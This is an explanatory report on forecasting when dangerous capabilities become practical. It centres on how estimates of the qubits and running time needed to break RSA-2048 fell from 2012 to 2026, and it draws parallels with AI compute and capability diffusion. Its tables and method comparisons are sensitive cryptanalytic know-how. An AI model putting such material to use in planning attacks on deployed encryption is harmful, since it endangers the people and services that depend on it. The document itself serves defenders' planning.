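# Forecasting when a known dangerous capability becomes practical as resource requirements fall

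## What does it mean for a dangerous capability to become practical?

Computer scientists have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA, a form of encryption that protects much of the internet. Nobody has publicly shown such a machine, and it is still unclear how large it would have to be or when somebody will have one. RSA is an unusually well documented case of a wider problem. People can know that a dangerous capability is possible long before anyone has the resources to use it, and those who must defend against it need some idea of when that will change. The same problem arises for artificial intelligence (AI), where the main resource is ordinary computing power instead of quantum hardware.

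### RSA and Shor's algorithm

Websites, banking, software updates and digital signatures all depend on mathematical locks like RSA, according to *Our estimate for factoring RSA-2048 with cat qubits* (2026), a post by the quantum hardware company Alice & Bob. In simplified terms, the owner of a website using RSA picks two very large prime numbers (numbers that only 1 and themselves divide), multiplies them and publishes the product. Anyone can use the product to scramble a message to the owner or check the owner's signature. Unscrambling or signing takes a secret key, which anyone who knows the two primes can work out.

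Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy with pencil and paper. Recovering 53 and 61 from 3,233, which is called factoring, takes some searching, and the work grows very quickly with the length of the number. In RSA-2048, the widely used version discussed here, the public number has 2,048 binary digits, or up to 617 decimal digits (Farkas, 2026, *A Quantum Computer Could Crack Major Internet Encryption in Just 3 Days*). *What Is Post-Quantum Cryptography?*, an explainer from the US standards agency NIST, estimates that a conventional computer would need billions of years to factor large enough numbers. Anyone who factors the public number can read the messages and sign as the owner.

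In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Prime Factorization and Discrete Logarithms on a Quantum Computer*, work first presented in 1994, Shor proved that a quantum computer could factor a number in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its length. Doubling the length therefore multiplies the work by a roughly fixed amount. Nobody has published a method with that property for conventional computers. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, Gidney (2025) calculated that a quantum computer would need 1.1 billion of the most demanding basic operations for a 1,024-bit number, 6.5 billion for 2,048 bits and 40 billion for 4,096 bits, or about six times as many with each doubling. Longer keys, a strong defence against conventional computers, therefore add little protection against quantum ones.

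Shor's result concerned a "hypothetical quantum computer". Nobody at the time knew how to build one, as Shor acknowledged. He added that small machines might be possible while large ones ran into fundamental difficulties, and he named error as the main obstacle.

### Why one reliable qubit takes hundreds of unreliable ones

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, the counterpart of the bits in an ordinary computer. Even a slight disturbance can corrupt a qubit during a calculation, so engineers spread one unit of information over many hardware units and keep checking these against each other to find and correct errors. The hardware units are called physical qubits, and the reliable unit they form together is called a logical qubit.

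Extra qubits also bring extra errors, so redundancy helps only if the physical qubits' error rate is already low enough. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (2024) describes an experiment in which Google's quantum team passed that point. The team combined 101 physical qubits into one logical qubit that kept its information 2.4 times as long as the best of them. Each step up in size cut the logical qubit's error rate by slightly more than half.

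That logical qubit still failed about once in 700 rounds of checking. Gidney, who works on the same team, aims for about one failure in a quadrillion rounds, because an error anywhere can spoil a run, and factoring an RSA-2048 number would take several runs of about 12 hours each at a million rounds per second. To reach that reliability, Gidney allots 1,352 physical qubits to each logical qubit in active use and 430 to each one in storage. About 1,400 logical qubits, plus working space, require almost 900,000 physical qubits, which Gidney rounds up to a million. The ratio depends on the error-correction scheme. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* gives a typical range of a few hundred to a few thousand physical qubits per logical qubit for the surface code, the well-established scheme used in Google's experiment. Some newer schemes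 need far fewer.

### Requirement, supply and crossing date

"Practical" can refer to any of three events, which may be decades apart. First, someone shows that the capability is possible in principle. Later, it becomes affordable to the best-funded actor, perhaps a large state or a very rich company. Later still, it becomes affordable to many actors. Breaking RSA-2048 was shown to be possible in principle in 1994, but 32 years later there is no public record of either of the other two events. The distinction matters to defenders because a capability that only one intelligence service has threatens different people from one that any criminal group can rent.

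The *requirement* is the resources needed to achieve a capability at a given date, using the best published method. *Supply* is the resources a given kind of actor can obtain at that date. The *crossing date* is the first date when supply meets the requirement. Because supply differs between actors, one capability has several crossing dates, and a forecast that does not name the actor is hard to interpret.

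The resources a capability requires and the resources available both change over time. The estimated number of physical qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell from a billion in 2012 to under a million in 2025, according to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Londe, 2026) puts the number at about 23,000, but assumes a different kind of hardware. Google attributes the drop from 2019 to 2025 to better algorithms and error correction, with the hardware assumptions unchanged. A requirement can therefore fall on the day somebody publishes a better method, without any laboratory having built anything.

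The supply of qubits grows more visibly, but it is harder to measure than headlines suggest. Google's Willow chip has 105 physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) reports that machines that use single atoms as qubits have run error-corrected processing on up to 500 qubits, and that researchers have trapped more than 6,000 atoms in one array. But nobody had yet computed with the largest array, of 6,100 atoms, when Physics World described it. The largest supply in 2026 was therefore about a hundred qubits, a few hundred or several thousand, depending on what one counts. Qubits that can already take part in an error-corrected calculation seem the right ones to compare with the requirement.

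A forecaster has to track both the resources a task requires and the resources available. Suppose a task needs a million qubits and the largest machine has a thousand. If machines double in size every year and the requirement stays the same, a machine will be large enough in about ten years. If the requirement also halves every year, it will take about five years, and a forecast based only on hardware will be five years too late.

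An estimate of the resources an attack requires should also state how long the attack would take. The start-up Oratomic has proposed a machine of some 10,000 qubits that could factor an RSA-2048 number, but Physics World puts the running time at 120 years. With about 100,000 qubits, it would take 97 days. The smaller machine would be too slow to be useful to almost anyone, so a headline giving only its qubit count would make the danger seem much nearer than the calculation supports.

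### The same terms for AI

Compute, the arithmetic that chips perform, is the most commonly measured resource for AI models. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to build a model. The developer pays for it once per model, and it is easy enough to count that lawmakers have set thresholds for it in AI rules.

A model also uses compute each time it runs. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* reports that the International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review for governments, links the past year's improvement partly to "inference-time scaling", which gives a model more computing power to work through intermediate steps before it answers. An AI capability therefore requires compute both to build the model and to run it, and to some extent a developer can use more for one to reduce the amount needed for the other.

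Algorithmic progress means finding methods that reach the same result with fewer resources. For example, *Route Planning in Transportation Networks* (Bast, Delling and colleagues, 2015) compares ways to find the fastest drive between two random points on a map of Western Europe with 18 million road junctions. The textbook method searches outward from the starting point, examines about 9 million junctions and takes 2.2 seconds. A newer method first needs five minutes to prepare the map, mainly by adding shortcuts. Each request then involves about 280 junctions and takes 110 microseconds on the same processor, which is roughly 20,000 times faster. The fastest method in the comparison needs 60 hours of preparation and then answers millions of times faster than the textbook method. All of these methods find the same shortest travel time. Preparing the map, like training an AI model, is worthwhile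 only if many requests will follow.

In AI, better methods and cheaper chips usually work together. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They describe the relation with two functions:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

An investment of *i* dollars buys *f_h(i)* operations at current hardware prices, and current methods, *f_a*, turn those operations into a performance *p*. As both functions improve, the same performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and the same budget buys more performance, which they call the performance effect.

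Pilz and colleagues follow an unnamed "Capability X" as it spreads through three kinds of actor. The largest investors are the first to train a model that has it, followed by companies with moderate budgets, and finally by individuals and academic groups. By then the largest investors are well ahead with something better. The capability has gone from "affordable to the best-funded actor" to "affordable to many". Unlike a quantum computer, a trained model is a file, so if its developer publishes it or a thief copies it, others avoid the cost of training and need only the compute to run it. Someone who stole the design for a quantum computer would still have to build one. Pilz and colleagues also point out that training a large model takes skilled researchers as well as compute.

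### What one can calculate in advance

The two cases differ mainly in the task. The RSA problem is exactly defined as finding the two prime factors of a given number, and multiplication checks the answer. A researcher can therefore count the operations, assume a speed and an error rate for the hardware, and calculate the resources needed before any suitable machine exists. Gidney assumed qubits that make one error in a thousand operations and a machine that completes a round of error checking every microsecond, and estimated that the task would take less than a week with fewer than a million qubits. If real hardware turns out worse, others can see which assumption failed and redo the calculation. Gidney also repeats a cryptographers' saying that "attacks always get better", and because the estimate is for the best method so far, the true minimum may be lower.

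For most AI capabilities, such as solving a particular kind of programming problem, nobody can derive the number of operations required. Pilz and colleagues distinguish a model's performance, measured for example by its accuracy in predicting the next word of a text, from its capabilities, the real problems it can solve. Performance rises fairly smoothly with compute, but capabilities may appear abruptly. Developers may not notice a new capability immediately, and some dangerous ones may be discovered only after wide release. The International AI Safety Report, as quoted by Computer Weekly, says that how models acquire new capabilities is "often difficult to predict, even for developers".

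In a recent example from cryptography, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, two leading AI developers, announced jointly on 5 December 2026 that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithm, withheld their methods and saw no immediate threat to the public. They said they test such abilities to learn what their models can do before release, which means they learned of this capability only after the models existed. The announcement also shows why any published requirement, including the one for breaking RSA, may be too high, since an actor with an unpublished method may need less.

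Researchers proved that a quantum computer could break RSA decades before anyone could build one capable of doing so, and they have used the time to re-estimate the resources required. With an AI capability, the first proof that it is possible is often a well-funded developer's working model, so the first two of the three events happen together. Forecasters then have a firm figure for the required resources only after the first crossing date has passed. That figure can help them estimate when other actors will follow, but it comes too late to predict the first crossing.

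## How far have the estimates for breaking RSA-2048 fallen?

The estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 fell a thousandfold between 2012 and 2025, under roughly the same assumptions about the hardware. In 2026 three companies published designs with between about 11,000 and 100,000 qubits, but these assume different hardware, and the smallest would take decades to break a key.

Fowler, Mariantoni and colleagues estimated in *Surface codes* (2012) that factoring a 2,000-bit number would take a billion qubits. Gidney and Ekerå cut the estimate to 20 million in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (2019). They also restated earlier estimates in common units, including O'Gorman and Campbell's from 2017 and Gheorghiu and Mosca's from early 2019.

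The three designs of 2026 come from the Sydney start-up Iceberg Quantum (Webster, Berent and colleagues, *The Pinnacle Architecture*), Oratomic (Cain, Xu and colleagues, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits*) and Alice & Bob, where Londe and nine co-authors worked on cat qubits. For the newest estimate, from November 2026, Sharma and Lau (*Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*) looked for a faster calculation on the same kind of machine as Gidney's.

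In the table, a cycle is one round of error checking. Qubit-days are physical qubits multiplied by days of running time, a rough measure of total machine use. If a design needs several runs, the time is the total for all of them.

| Estimate | Date | Physical qubits | Running time | Qubit-days (millions) | Hardware assumed | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fowler and colleagues | Aug 2012 | 1 billion | 1.1 days | 1,100 | Flat grid, links between neighbours, 1 µs cycle | 0.1% |
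| O'Gorman and Campbell | 2017 | 230 million | 3.7 days | 850 | Links between any qubits, 10 µs cycle | 0.1% |
| Gheorghiu and Mosca | Feb 2019 | 170 million | 1 day | 170 | Flat grid, links between neighbours, 0.2 µs cycle | 0.1% |
| Gidney and Ekerå | May 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | 5.9 | Flat grid, links between neighbours, 1 µs cycle | 0.1% |
| Gidney | May 2025 | 897,864 | 4.96 days | 4.5 | As in 2019 | 0.1% |
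| Webster and colleagues | Feb 2026 | 98,000 | About a month | 2.9 | Longer links, new code, 1 µs cycle | 0.1% |
| Cain and colleagues, smallest machines | Mar 2026 | 11,000 to 14,000 | About 25 to 110 years | 120 to 440 | Movable atoms, new code, 1 ms cycle | Just under 0.1% |
| Cain and colleagues, fastest machine | Mar 2026 | 102,000 | 97 days | 9.9 | Movable atoms, new code, 1 ms cycle | About 0.1% |
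| Londe | Oct 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.07 | Cat qubits, new code, 1 µs cycle | 0.05%, one kind of error only |
| Sharma and Lau | Nov 2026 | 997,192 | 2.66 days | 2.7 | As in 2019 | 0.1% |

### Which figures are comparable

An estimate can fall because researchers found a better method or because they assumed a better machine. A better method makes hardware of a given quality more dangerous, but engineers still have to build the hardware that a more generous assumption describes. Comparing estimates that assume the same kind of hardware and the same error rates isolates the effect of method.

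The cleanest comparison is between the 2019 and 2025 estimates, because Gidney kept the grid, cycle time and error rate shown in the table, as well as the ten-microsecond reaction time, which is how long the control computer takes to interpret a measurement and respond. Under these assumptions, the estimated qubit count fell 22-fold in six years.

Extending the series back to 2012 means including estimates that rest on different assumptions. Gidney and Ekerå accept the 2012 estimate as comparable because it uses the same basic cost model. Gheorghiu and Mosca assumed cycles five times as fast. O'Gorman and Campbell let any qubit interact with any other. Gidney and Ekerå called the differences in that case substantial in 2019, although Gidney's 2025 chart of comparable estimates includes it. These differences affect the middle of the series more than its ends. From the first estimate to the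 last, the estimated qubit count fell about 1,000-fold, or by half every 15 or 16 months.

That rate is uncertain because it depends on the starting figure. The quantum-security site PostQuantum, in *Pinnacle Architecture* (2026), corrected its own history to give the published 2012 estimate as about 220 million qubits. The October 2012 version of the paper gives "about a billion", and Google uses the billion figure, as do Gidney and Ekerå. The halving time is about 19 months if one starts from 220 million, or from a 2010 estimate of 620 million by Jones and colleagues, which Gidney and Ekerå also treat as comparable.

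The fall also came in jumps. Between February and May 2019 the estimate dropped from 170 million qubits to 20 million, even though the lower estimate assumed slower cycles. Gidney's chart shows nothing lower until his own result six years later. Anyone looking at the series in 2024 could reasonably have concluded that the requirement had levelled off. A halving time averaged over half a dozen points is a fair summary of the past, but it is little help in predicting when the next jump will come.

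Under the same hardware assumptions, the estimated number of qubits needed to break RSA-2048 has not fallen since 2025. Sharma and Lau stayed within Gidney's limit of a million qubits and shortened the run by about 14%, from the 3.10 days their model gives for Gidney's settings to 2.66 days. Gidney's own estimate was 4.96 days, but most of the difference between that and 2.66 comes from how Sharma and Lau calculate time.

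*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush et al., 2026), a Google paper mainly about a different kind of encryption, applies the same test. It charts the RSA estimates but leaves out those that reach lower numbers through better-connected or less error-prone hardware. That is the right choice for measuring progress in methods, but it may be too strict for judging danger, since an attacker can use whichever hardware works.

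### Qubits or qubit-days?

Gidney and Ekerå's estimate of 20 million qubits for eight hours comes to about 6.7 million qubit-days. Gidney's later estimate of 897,864 qubits for 4.96 days comes to about 4.5 million. The number of qubits fell by a factor of 22, but the machine has to run 15 times as long, so the total qubit-days fell by only about a third. The drop is about a quarter if measured from Gidney and Ekerå's unrounded figure of 5.9 million.

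Both the size of the drop and its trend depend on the measure used. The estimated qubit count fell nearly as fast after 2019 as before, halving about every 16 months instead of every 14. Estimated qubit-days fell almost 190-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 11 months, but at the pace of the following six years, the next halving would take 10 to 15 years.

Both measures are useful. Gidney treats the number of qubits as a key metric because it determines how large a machine somebody must build, which matters most for the first crossing date. Once suitable machines exist, qubit-days determine how many keys their owner can break. For example, 20 million good qubits could break three keys a day as one machine running the 2019 design, or four or five as 22 machines running the 2025 design. The 2025 design therefore greatly reduces the size of the machine needed to break a first key, but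 only modestly reduces the qubit-days needed per key.

Each headline figure comes from one of several designs that the same method allows. Gidney and Ekerå describe a version with 16 million qubits, a fifth fewer than their main design. It would take six days and use 90 million qubit-days, about 15 times as many as the main design. Sharma and Lau's fastest design needs 3.18 million qubits and 16.2 hours. Their design with the fewest qubit-days uses 1.84 million, 39% below what their model gives for Gidney's settings, but it needs roughly 1.6 million qubits.

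Some researchers count operations instead. By that measure, the 2025 estimate was worse than the 2019 one, because Gidney's method needs 6.5 billion of the most demanding operations, up from 2.7 billion. *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has since brought the count below a billion, but it does not convert that count into physical qubits or days. A design with fewer operations can take longer to run. Sharma and Lau's design with the fewest operations takes 25.9 hours, almost ten hours longer than their fastest, because some of its steps are slower on the hardware.

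### Pinnacle: fewer qubits, longer links

In the surface code, each logical qubit has its own patch of hardware and every check involves neighbouring qubits. Iceberg's Pinnacle design instead uses quantum low-density parity-check codes, which store many logical qubits in a shared block. According to PostQuantum, each block holds 16 logical qubits in about 1,600 physical ones, including the equipment for computing on them. That is about 100 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with Gidney's 1,352 for a logical qubit in active use. The trade-off is that the checks have to link qubits that are some distance apart.

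Webster and colleagues assume the same error rate, cycle time and reaction time as Gidney. They point out that the links never span more than a fixed distance, however large the machine. As of a revision in May 2026, their faster versions would need about 94,000 qubits to finish in a month or about 381,000 to finish in a day. The one-day version uses roughly a seventh of the qubit-days. On slower hardware, with a cycle time of one millisecond and the same error rate, finishing in a month would take 9.5 million qubits.

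The links between qubits drew the most direct criticism. Babbush and colleagues describe a design in which each qubit connects to ten others in a pattern that does not fit on a flat surface, and suggest such a chip might be harder to make well than a larger, simpler one. Gidney accepts that longer links can save many qubits but told *New Scientist* that "making hardware is already the hardest part". Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who found the result plausible, raised the broader concern that the design assumes engineers can control 100,000 qubits about as well as they now control 100.

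Iceberg has since conceded part of the point about links. Manufacturers permanently fix the links on a superconducting chip, but the original Pinnacle design needs links that change during the calculation. A later version, Frozen Pinnacle, uses fixed links from each qubit to at most eight others and needs about 120,000 qubits for a month. On 22 October 2026 the company released Pinnacle 1.2, which PostQuantum reports needs 72,000 qubits for 3.7 days, or 99,000 for 5.0 days with fixed links. The fixed-link estimate is the right one to compare with Gidney's, and it has about the same running time with a ninth of the qubits. If it holds up, the complaint that Pinnacle saves qubits mainly by running for a month no longer applies.

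The other main objection concerns the decoder, the conventional computer that uses the checks to work out which errors have occurred. Webster and colleagues allow it the same ten microseconds as Gidney does, although Gidney objects that their codes are much harder to decode. Their simulations used an optimisation method that is far too slow for a running machine, and they left others to develop a fast decoder. The published demonstrations that PostQuantum lists show mixed results. IBM decoded a 144-qubit code in under half a microsecond on a specialised chip. NVIDIA and Quantinuum, working with a live quantum processor, took 67 microseconds for a code of only 30 qubits. One of the original Pinnacle codes has 510 qubits. Speed alone does not seem to rule the design out, but nobody had demonstrated fast enough decoding for a code that large.

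### Atoms: a small machine and a very long wait

Cain and colleagues propose holding single atoms in beams of light and moving them so that distant qubits can interact, which suits the denser codes well. But they assume each cycle takes one millisecond, a thousand times as long as in the superconducting designs.

The 10,000 qubits in their title are for breaking elliptic-curve encryption. Their smallest machines for RSA-2048 have 11,033 and 13,255 atoms. Using the same hardware model, Sharma and Lau calculated that the smaller machine would take about 110 years and the larger about 25. The larger would therefore use over 120 million qubit-days, about 20 times the 2019 total and among the highest in the series, even though its qubit count is among the lowest.

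The 102,000-atom version is more relevant to an attacker but less certain. It assumes that the machine can carry out up to 1,160 demanding operations at once, using a technique that researchers had tested in simulation on about ten simultaneous measurements. The team calls these estimates preliminary. It acknowledges that a recent experiment on a much smaller system needed several milliseconds per cycle, and that high-quality operations between atoms had so far worked only in regions of a few hundred atoms. The team also describes ways to read and move atoms much faster, which might eventually bring the calculation down to hours, but none of these is yet part of a complete machine.

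### Cat qubits: a bet on one kind of error

Qubits have two basic kinds of error. A bit flip turns a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, as can happen in an ordinary computer, while a phase flip disturbs the relation between the 0 and the 1 when a qubit is in a combination of both. A cat qubit is a superconducting circuit that makes bit flips extremely rare but phase flips somewhat more common. If bit flips are rare enough, the error-correcting code has to correct only phase flips, which takes much less hardware.

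Londe's team assumes a phase-flip rate of 0.05% and no bit flips. In practice, a qubit would have to go about 100 years between bit flips, and even then the flips would lengthen the calculation by about 11%. The team also proposes a much smaller test problem that would need only two months between flips, which it says is still "far beyond the bit-flip times measured to date".

The estimate would still be low if these assumptions failed. With an hour between bit flips, an extra layer of protection would raise the count to about 45,000 qubits, a twentieth of Gidney's. Doubling the phase-flip rate to 0.1% raises the requirement to only 25,673 qubits and 3.63 days. A design with a simpler code needs 49,649 qubits and 2.67 days. The team also gives a fast version that needs 610,530 qubits and 1.25 hours, but they extrapolated it from the main design without working it out in the same detail.

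Londe's team calculates that progress since 2010 has cut the qubit-days needed to break RSA-2048 by five orders of magnitude, from about 10 billion to 70,000. On broadly comparable hardware, the total fell by about three orders of magnitude, from 6.2 billion in 2010 to 4.5 million in 2025. Most of the remaining reduction depends on whether cat qubits perform as the company that makes them expects.

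### Defects and measured error rates

Real chips contain qubits that do not work, which is a problem for nearly all of these estimates. Gidney's model, for example, gives every qubit on the grid the same error rate. PostQuantum describes measurements by a Sydney team on an IBM chip, where a larger surface-code patch protected its information worse than a smaller one, even after the team had routed around the defective parts. In Google's experiment on its own chip, the larger patch did better, so the effect evidently depends on the hardware. Iceberg did not include manufacturing defects when it adapted Pinnacle to a planned silicon chip with 150,000 qubits.

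The assumed error rate of 0.1% is also better than many current machines achieve. PostQuantum's figures for two-qubit operations imply an average error of about 0.33% on Google's Willow chip and a median of 0.25% on IBM's Heron. The number of qubits needed rises steeply as the error rate approaches the limit above which error correction stops working. Fowler and colleagues found in 2012 that cutting errors tenfold would reduce their estimate from a billion qubits to about 130 million. Gidney and Ekerå called their numbers "ballpark figures".

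*Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026) replaces the single assumed error rate with the range that experimenters have measured on superconducting chips. The median requirement for RSA-2048 is then about 4.6 times the conventional figure, and the 90% interval spans a factor of about forty. A deadline based on the conventional figure therefore assumes optimistic hardware performance. That is probably the safer error for someone deciding when to replace RSA, but a forecast of the most likely crossing date should use the whole range.

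## Why did the estimates fall, and is there a lower limit?

The 22-fold fall in the estimated number of physical qubits between 2019 and 2025 came from two changes of roughly equal size. The calculation now needs fewer logical qubits, and each logical qubit needs fewer physical ones. The key advance in the calculation looked impractical when it first appeared. Researchers have suggested lower limits, but estimates have already dropped below at least one of them. They have also proved a few limits, though none on the number of qubits.

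### The 2019 to 2025 reduction in parts

Gidney and Ekerå's 2019 design used about 6,190 logical qubits, a little over three for each of the key's 2,048 bits. *Reducing the Number of Qubits in Quantum Factoring* (Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher, 2024) described a method that needs 1,633. It replaces arithmetic on one very large number with arithmetic on many small remainders, and it computes only a small part of the answer. Gidney streamlined this method for the 2025 estimate.

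| | 2019 design | 2024 method | 2025 design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical qubits | About 6,190 | 1,633 | 1,399 |
| Most demanding operations | 2.7 billion | 2 to 4 trillion | 6.5 billion |
| Physical qubits | 20 million | No estimate | 897,864 |

The range for the 2024 method comes from different ways of counting operations. Chevignard and colleagues' figures come to 3 or 4 trillion operations over 60 runs, while Gidney puts the total at 2 trillion.

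Between the 2019 and 2025 designs, the number of logical qubits fell by a factor of about 4.4. The number of physical qubits per logical qubit, averaged over the whole machine, fell by a further factor of five, from about 3,200 to about 640.

Denser storage accounts for roughly half of that second factor. About 1,280 of the logical qubits in Gidney's design are idle most of the time, and a second layer of error correction packs them three times as densely as active ones, so they occupy 550,000 physical qubits instead of 1.7 million. Without the denser packing, the whole machine would need about 2.1 million physical qubits.

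Most of the remaining reduction comes from shrinking the dedicated areas of hardware that prepare special quantum states, which the most demanding operations use up. Each area covered 15 by 8 patches of the chip in the 2019 design and covers 3 by 4 in the 2025 design, a tenth of the space. The 2025 design also has fewer of these areas, which is one reason the calculation takes days instead of hours.

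### Where the pieces came from

Older designs measured and reused a single qubit for the input of the calculation, so nearly all their logical qubits were workspace. In 2017, Ekerå and Håstad showed that for RSA numbers the input could shrink from two qubits per key bit to a little over half a qubit per key bit, though the calculation would have to run several times. In 2019, May and Schlieper showed that the output could in principle shrink to a single qubit. They noted that the two results would combine well, but left open whether such a small output could be computed without a large workspace.

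Chevignard and colleagues found a way by adapting theoretical work from the 1980s on doing arithmetic in very few steps on parallel machines, using it to save memory instead of time. They remark that a crude version of their result follows from combining older theorems, although this "does not seem to have been noticed before" in connection with Shor's algorithm.

Their 2024 method reads the input many times, so it cannot reuse one qubit for the whole input and must keep all the input qubits throughout the run. Most of the memory in Gidney's design is therefore idle, and dense storage works well for idle memory. Google's team had worked out dense storage in 2023, but it would have saved much less in a design made up almost entirely of workspace.

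According to Google, the two error-correction techniques, dense storage and a more efficient way of preparing special states, also reduce the resources needed to simulate chemistry and materials. Google's team developed both techniques and then combined them with the other advances, so the work behind the reduction was less scattered than a list of papers suggests. Even so, someone who followed only factoring algorithms could have foreseen at most the factor of 4.4, while error-correction research alone gave no reason to expect that a factoring machine would soon consist mostly of idle memory.

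### A thousand times the work

Chevignard and colleagues announced their method on 16 February 2024. It needed about a thousand times as many operations as the 2019 design, and Gidney later called this "a strikingly inefficient spacetime trade-off". At the pace of Gidney's 2025 machine, the method's 2 trillion operations would take roughly four years. The team had tested the arithmetic on a desktop computer, using a 2,048-bit number from a public factoring challenge, but had not written out the full quantum circuit. They described their resource estimates as preliminary and open to significant improvement.

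Fifteen months later Gidney had cut the number of operations more than 100-fold, to a little over twice the 2019 figure. In early 2024 the new method did not yet make RSA easier to break, but it had removed an obstacle many people thought permanent, and hardly anyone had tried to make it efficient. A forecaster who asked only whether it made RSA easier to break would have missed the result behind the next large drop in the estimates.

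Not every promising method develops this way. In 2023 Regev found a factoring algorithm whose operations per run grow more slowly with the length of the number, the first such improvement in nearly three decades. But it needs many more runs, so the total number of operations does not fall. Kahanamoku-Meyer, Ragavan and colleagues (2024) judge in *The Jacobi Factoring Circuit* that the amount of resources it needs in practice "seems rather large". Gidney built on a different method, published in 2024. Regev's algorithm may still improve a hundredfold too, but nothing published so far makes that safe to assume.

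### The supposed minimum of one logical qubit per bit

Before 2024, the known design with the fewest qubits needed about 1.5 logical qubits per bit of the key. Zalka published it in 2006 in *Shor's algorithm with fewer (pure) qubits*, and added that "maybe even fewer" would do. According to Gidney, many people assumed that one qubit per bit was the minimum. This seemed reasonable because the calculation handles numbers as long as the key, and storing a 2,048-bit number takes 2,048 qubits.

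Nobody had proved this assumption. It was true of every known method until somebody found a way to avoid ever holding the whole number. It had lasted through much of the 30 years since Shor's discovery, even though many people were looking for ways to save qubits.

The 2024 method also has a minimum, because its input takes at least half a qubit per bit, or 1,024 logical qubits for RSA-2048. The remaining overhead has been hard to reduce. In November 2026, *Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis* reported a search, guided by language models, that cut operations by up to 78.6% but lowered the smallest workable number of logical qubits only from 1,323 to 1,306. Sharma and Lau got down to 1,271, but with 11 billion operations and a run of more than seven days. The number of logical qubits can therefore fall by only about another fifth with this method.

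A different method might need even fewer qubits. Kahanamoku-Meyer and colleagues showed how to factor certain numbers with a qubit count that grows more slowly than the number's length. Their most striking example is a number formed by multiplying the square of a large prime by a much smaller prime. RSA keys do not have this form, and the team lists extending the method to other numbers as an open problem. Still, the result shows that factoring does not always require half a qubit per bit, even for numbers that are hard for conventional computers to factor.

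### Another factor of ten

At the end of the 2025 paper, Gidney could "see no way" to reduce the qubit count by another order of magnitude without changing the physical assumptions, and could not plausibly claim that a hundred thousand noisy qubits would be enough. The paper gives no detailed reason, but its figures suggest one. The smallest possible input, 1,024 logical qubits, would alone need about 440,000 physical qubits in the paper's densest storage. A tenfold cut would require much denser storage or a method not bound by the minimum of half a logical qubit per bit.

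Nine months later Webster and colleagues published the Pinnacle design, which needs just under 100,000 qubits. But Pinnacle does not use Gidney's flat grid, and the atom and cat-qubit designs change the hardware even more. Sharma and Lau kept all of Gidney's assumptions, and their estimate stayed near a million qubits.

The 2026 estimates reach lower figures by changing the assumptions that Gidney had held fixed, so they do not refute what Gidney wrote. Still, a defender who had read the statement as a forecast that every design would need more than 100,000 qubits would have been wrong within a year.

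The new designs also build on the old ones. Webster and colleagues run Gidney's algorithm on their hardware, and Londe and co-authors adapted one of its main components to cat qubits. Sharma and Lau calculate that their improvements to the algorithm would shorten the run on Pinnacle, on cat qubits and on the slower, more compact type of atom machine, but not on a second type of atom machine. A better algorithm can therefore lower the requirement on several kinds of hardware, including kinds its inventor did not have in mind. Gidney argued for replacing RSA on schedule, rather than treating the remark about a factor of ten as a safety margin, because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

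### What a proved limit looks like

Every estimate in the series is an upper bound, meaning that the task needs at most that much if the hardware behaves as assumed. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a computer-checked proof that about 6,190 logical qubits are enough to factor an RSA-2048 number with a probability of at least two thirds. It takes the resources needed for each run from the 2019 design. Gidney's design uses fewer than a quarter as many logical qubits, which is consistent with the proof because showing that a number is enough does not rule out a smaller one.

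A lower bound is much harder to establish because it has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Researchers usually make the problem manageable by restricting what a method may do. Shor's algorithm also solves the discrete logarithm, a related problem on which other common encryption depends. In *Quantum Complexity for Discrete Logarithms and Related Problems* (2023), Hhan, Yamakawa and Yun used such restrictions to establish a lower bound for this problem, and they knew of no earlier one for quantum computers.

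They considered only "generic" algorithms, which can combine the elements of a mathematical group but can't exploit how those elements are written down. They proved that any such algorithm running purely on a quantum computer needs a number of combining steps at least proportional to the problem's length in bits. Shor's algorithm already scales this way, so no generic method can be much better by this measure. The proof still leaves room for some improvement, because the minimum for a 2,048-bit problem is about 512 steps and the basic version of Shor's algorithm takes about 8,200. Hhan (2024), in *A New Approach to Generic Lower Bounds*, roughly doubled the minimum with a simpler proof.

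Hhan also obtained a similar bound for the central step of Shor's factoring algorithm and for one class of factoring methods. But in this model the algorithm does not know the number it is factoring, while a real attacker can read it from the public key. Hhan withheld the number because the proof would otherwise have depended on unproved assumptions.

These theorems set a minimum number of combining steps for the methods they cover, but no minimum number of physical qubits or days of running time. Each step can still be made to use fewer resources, and error correction can still improve. Methods can also fall outside the theorems' restrictions. Hhan and colleagues acknowledge that an older algorithm beats their limit on how far parallel work can shorten the calculation by exploiting the way the numbers are written. The 2024 factoring method, the most important recent saving, also depends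 on properties of ordinary whole numbers, so it does not seem to be generic in their sense, which would put it outside the scope of these proofs.

### How much further can the estimates fall?

When no lower limit has been proved, forecasters have to judge how much it means that researchers have not found a better method. It is some evidence that no better method exists, and it becomes stronger as more people search in more varied ways. The Google paper *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* says that resource estimates "cannot drop indefinitely". It adds that algorithms for breaking RSA may be closer to optimal than those for elliptic-curve encryption, because researchers have published significantly more work on RSA. The paper's own estimate for elliptic curves, under half a million physical qubits, is almost 20 times lower than an earlier one, which fits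 the idea that the less-studied problem had more room for improvement.

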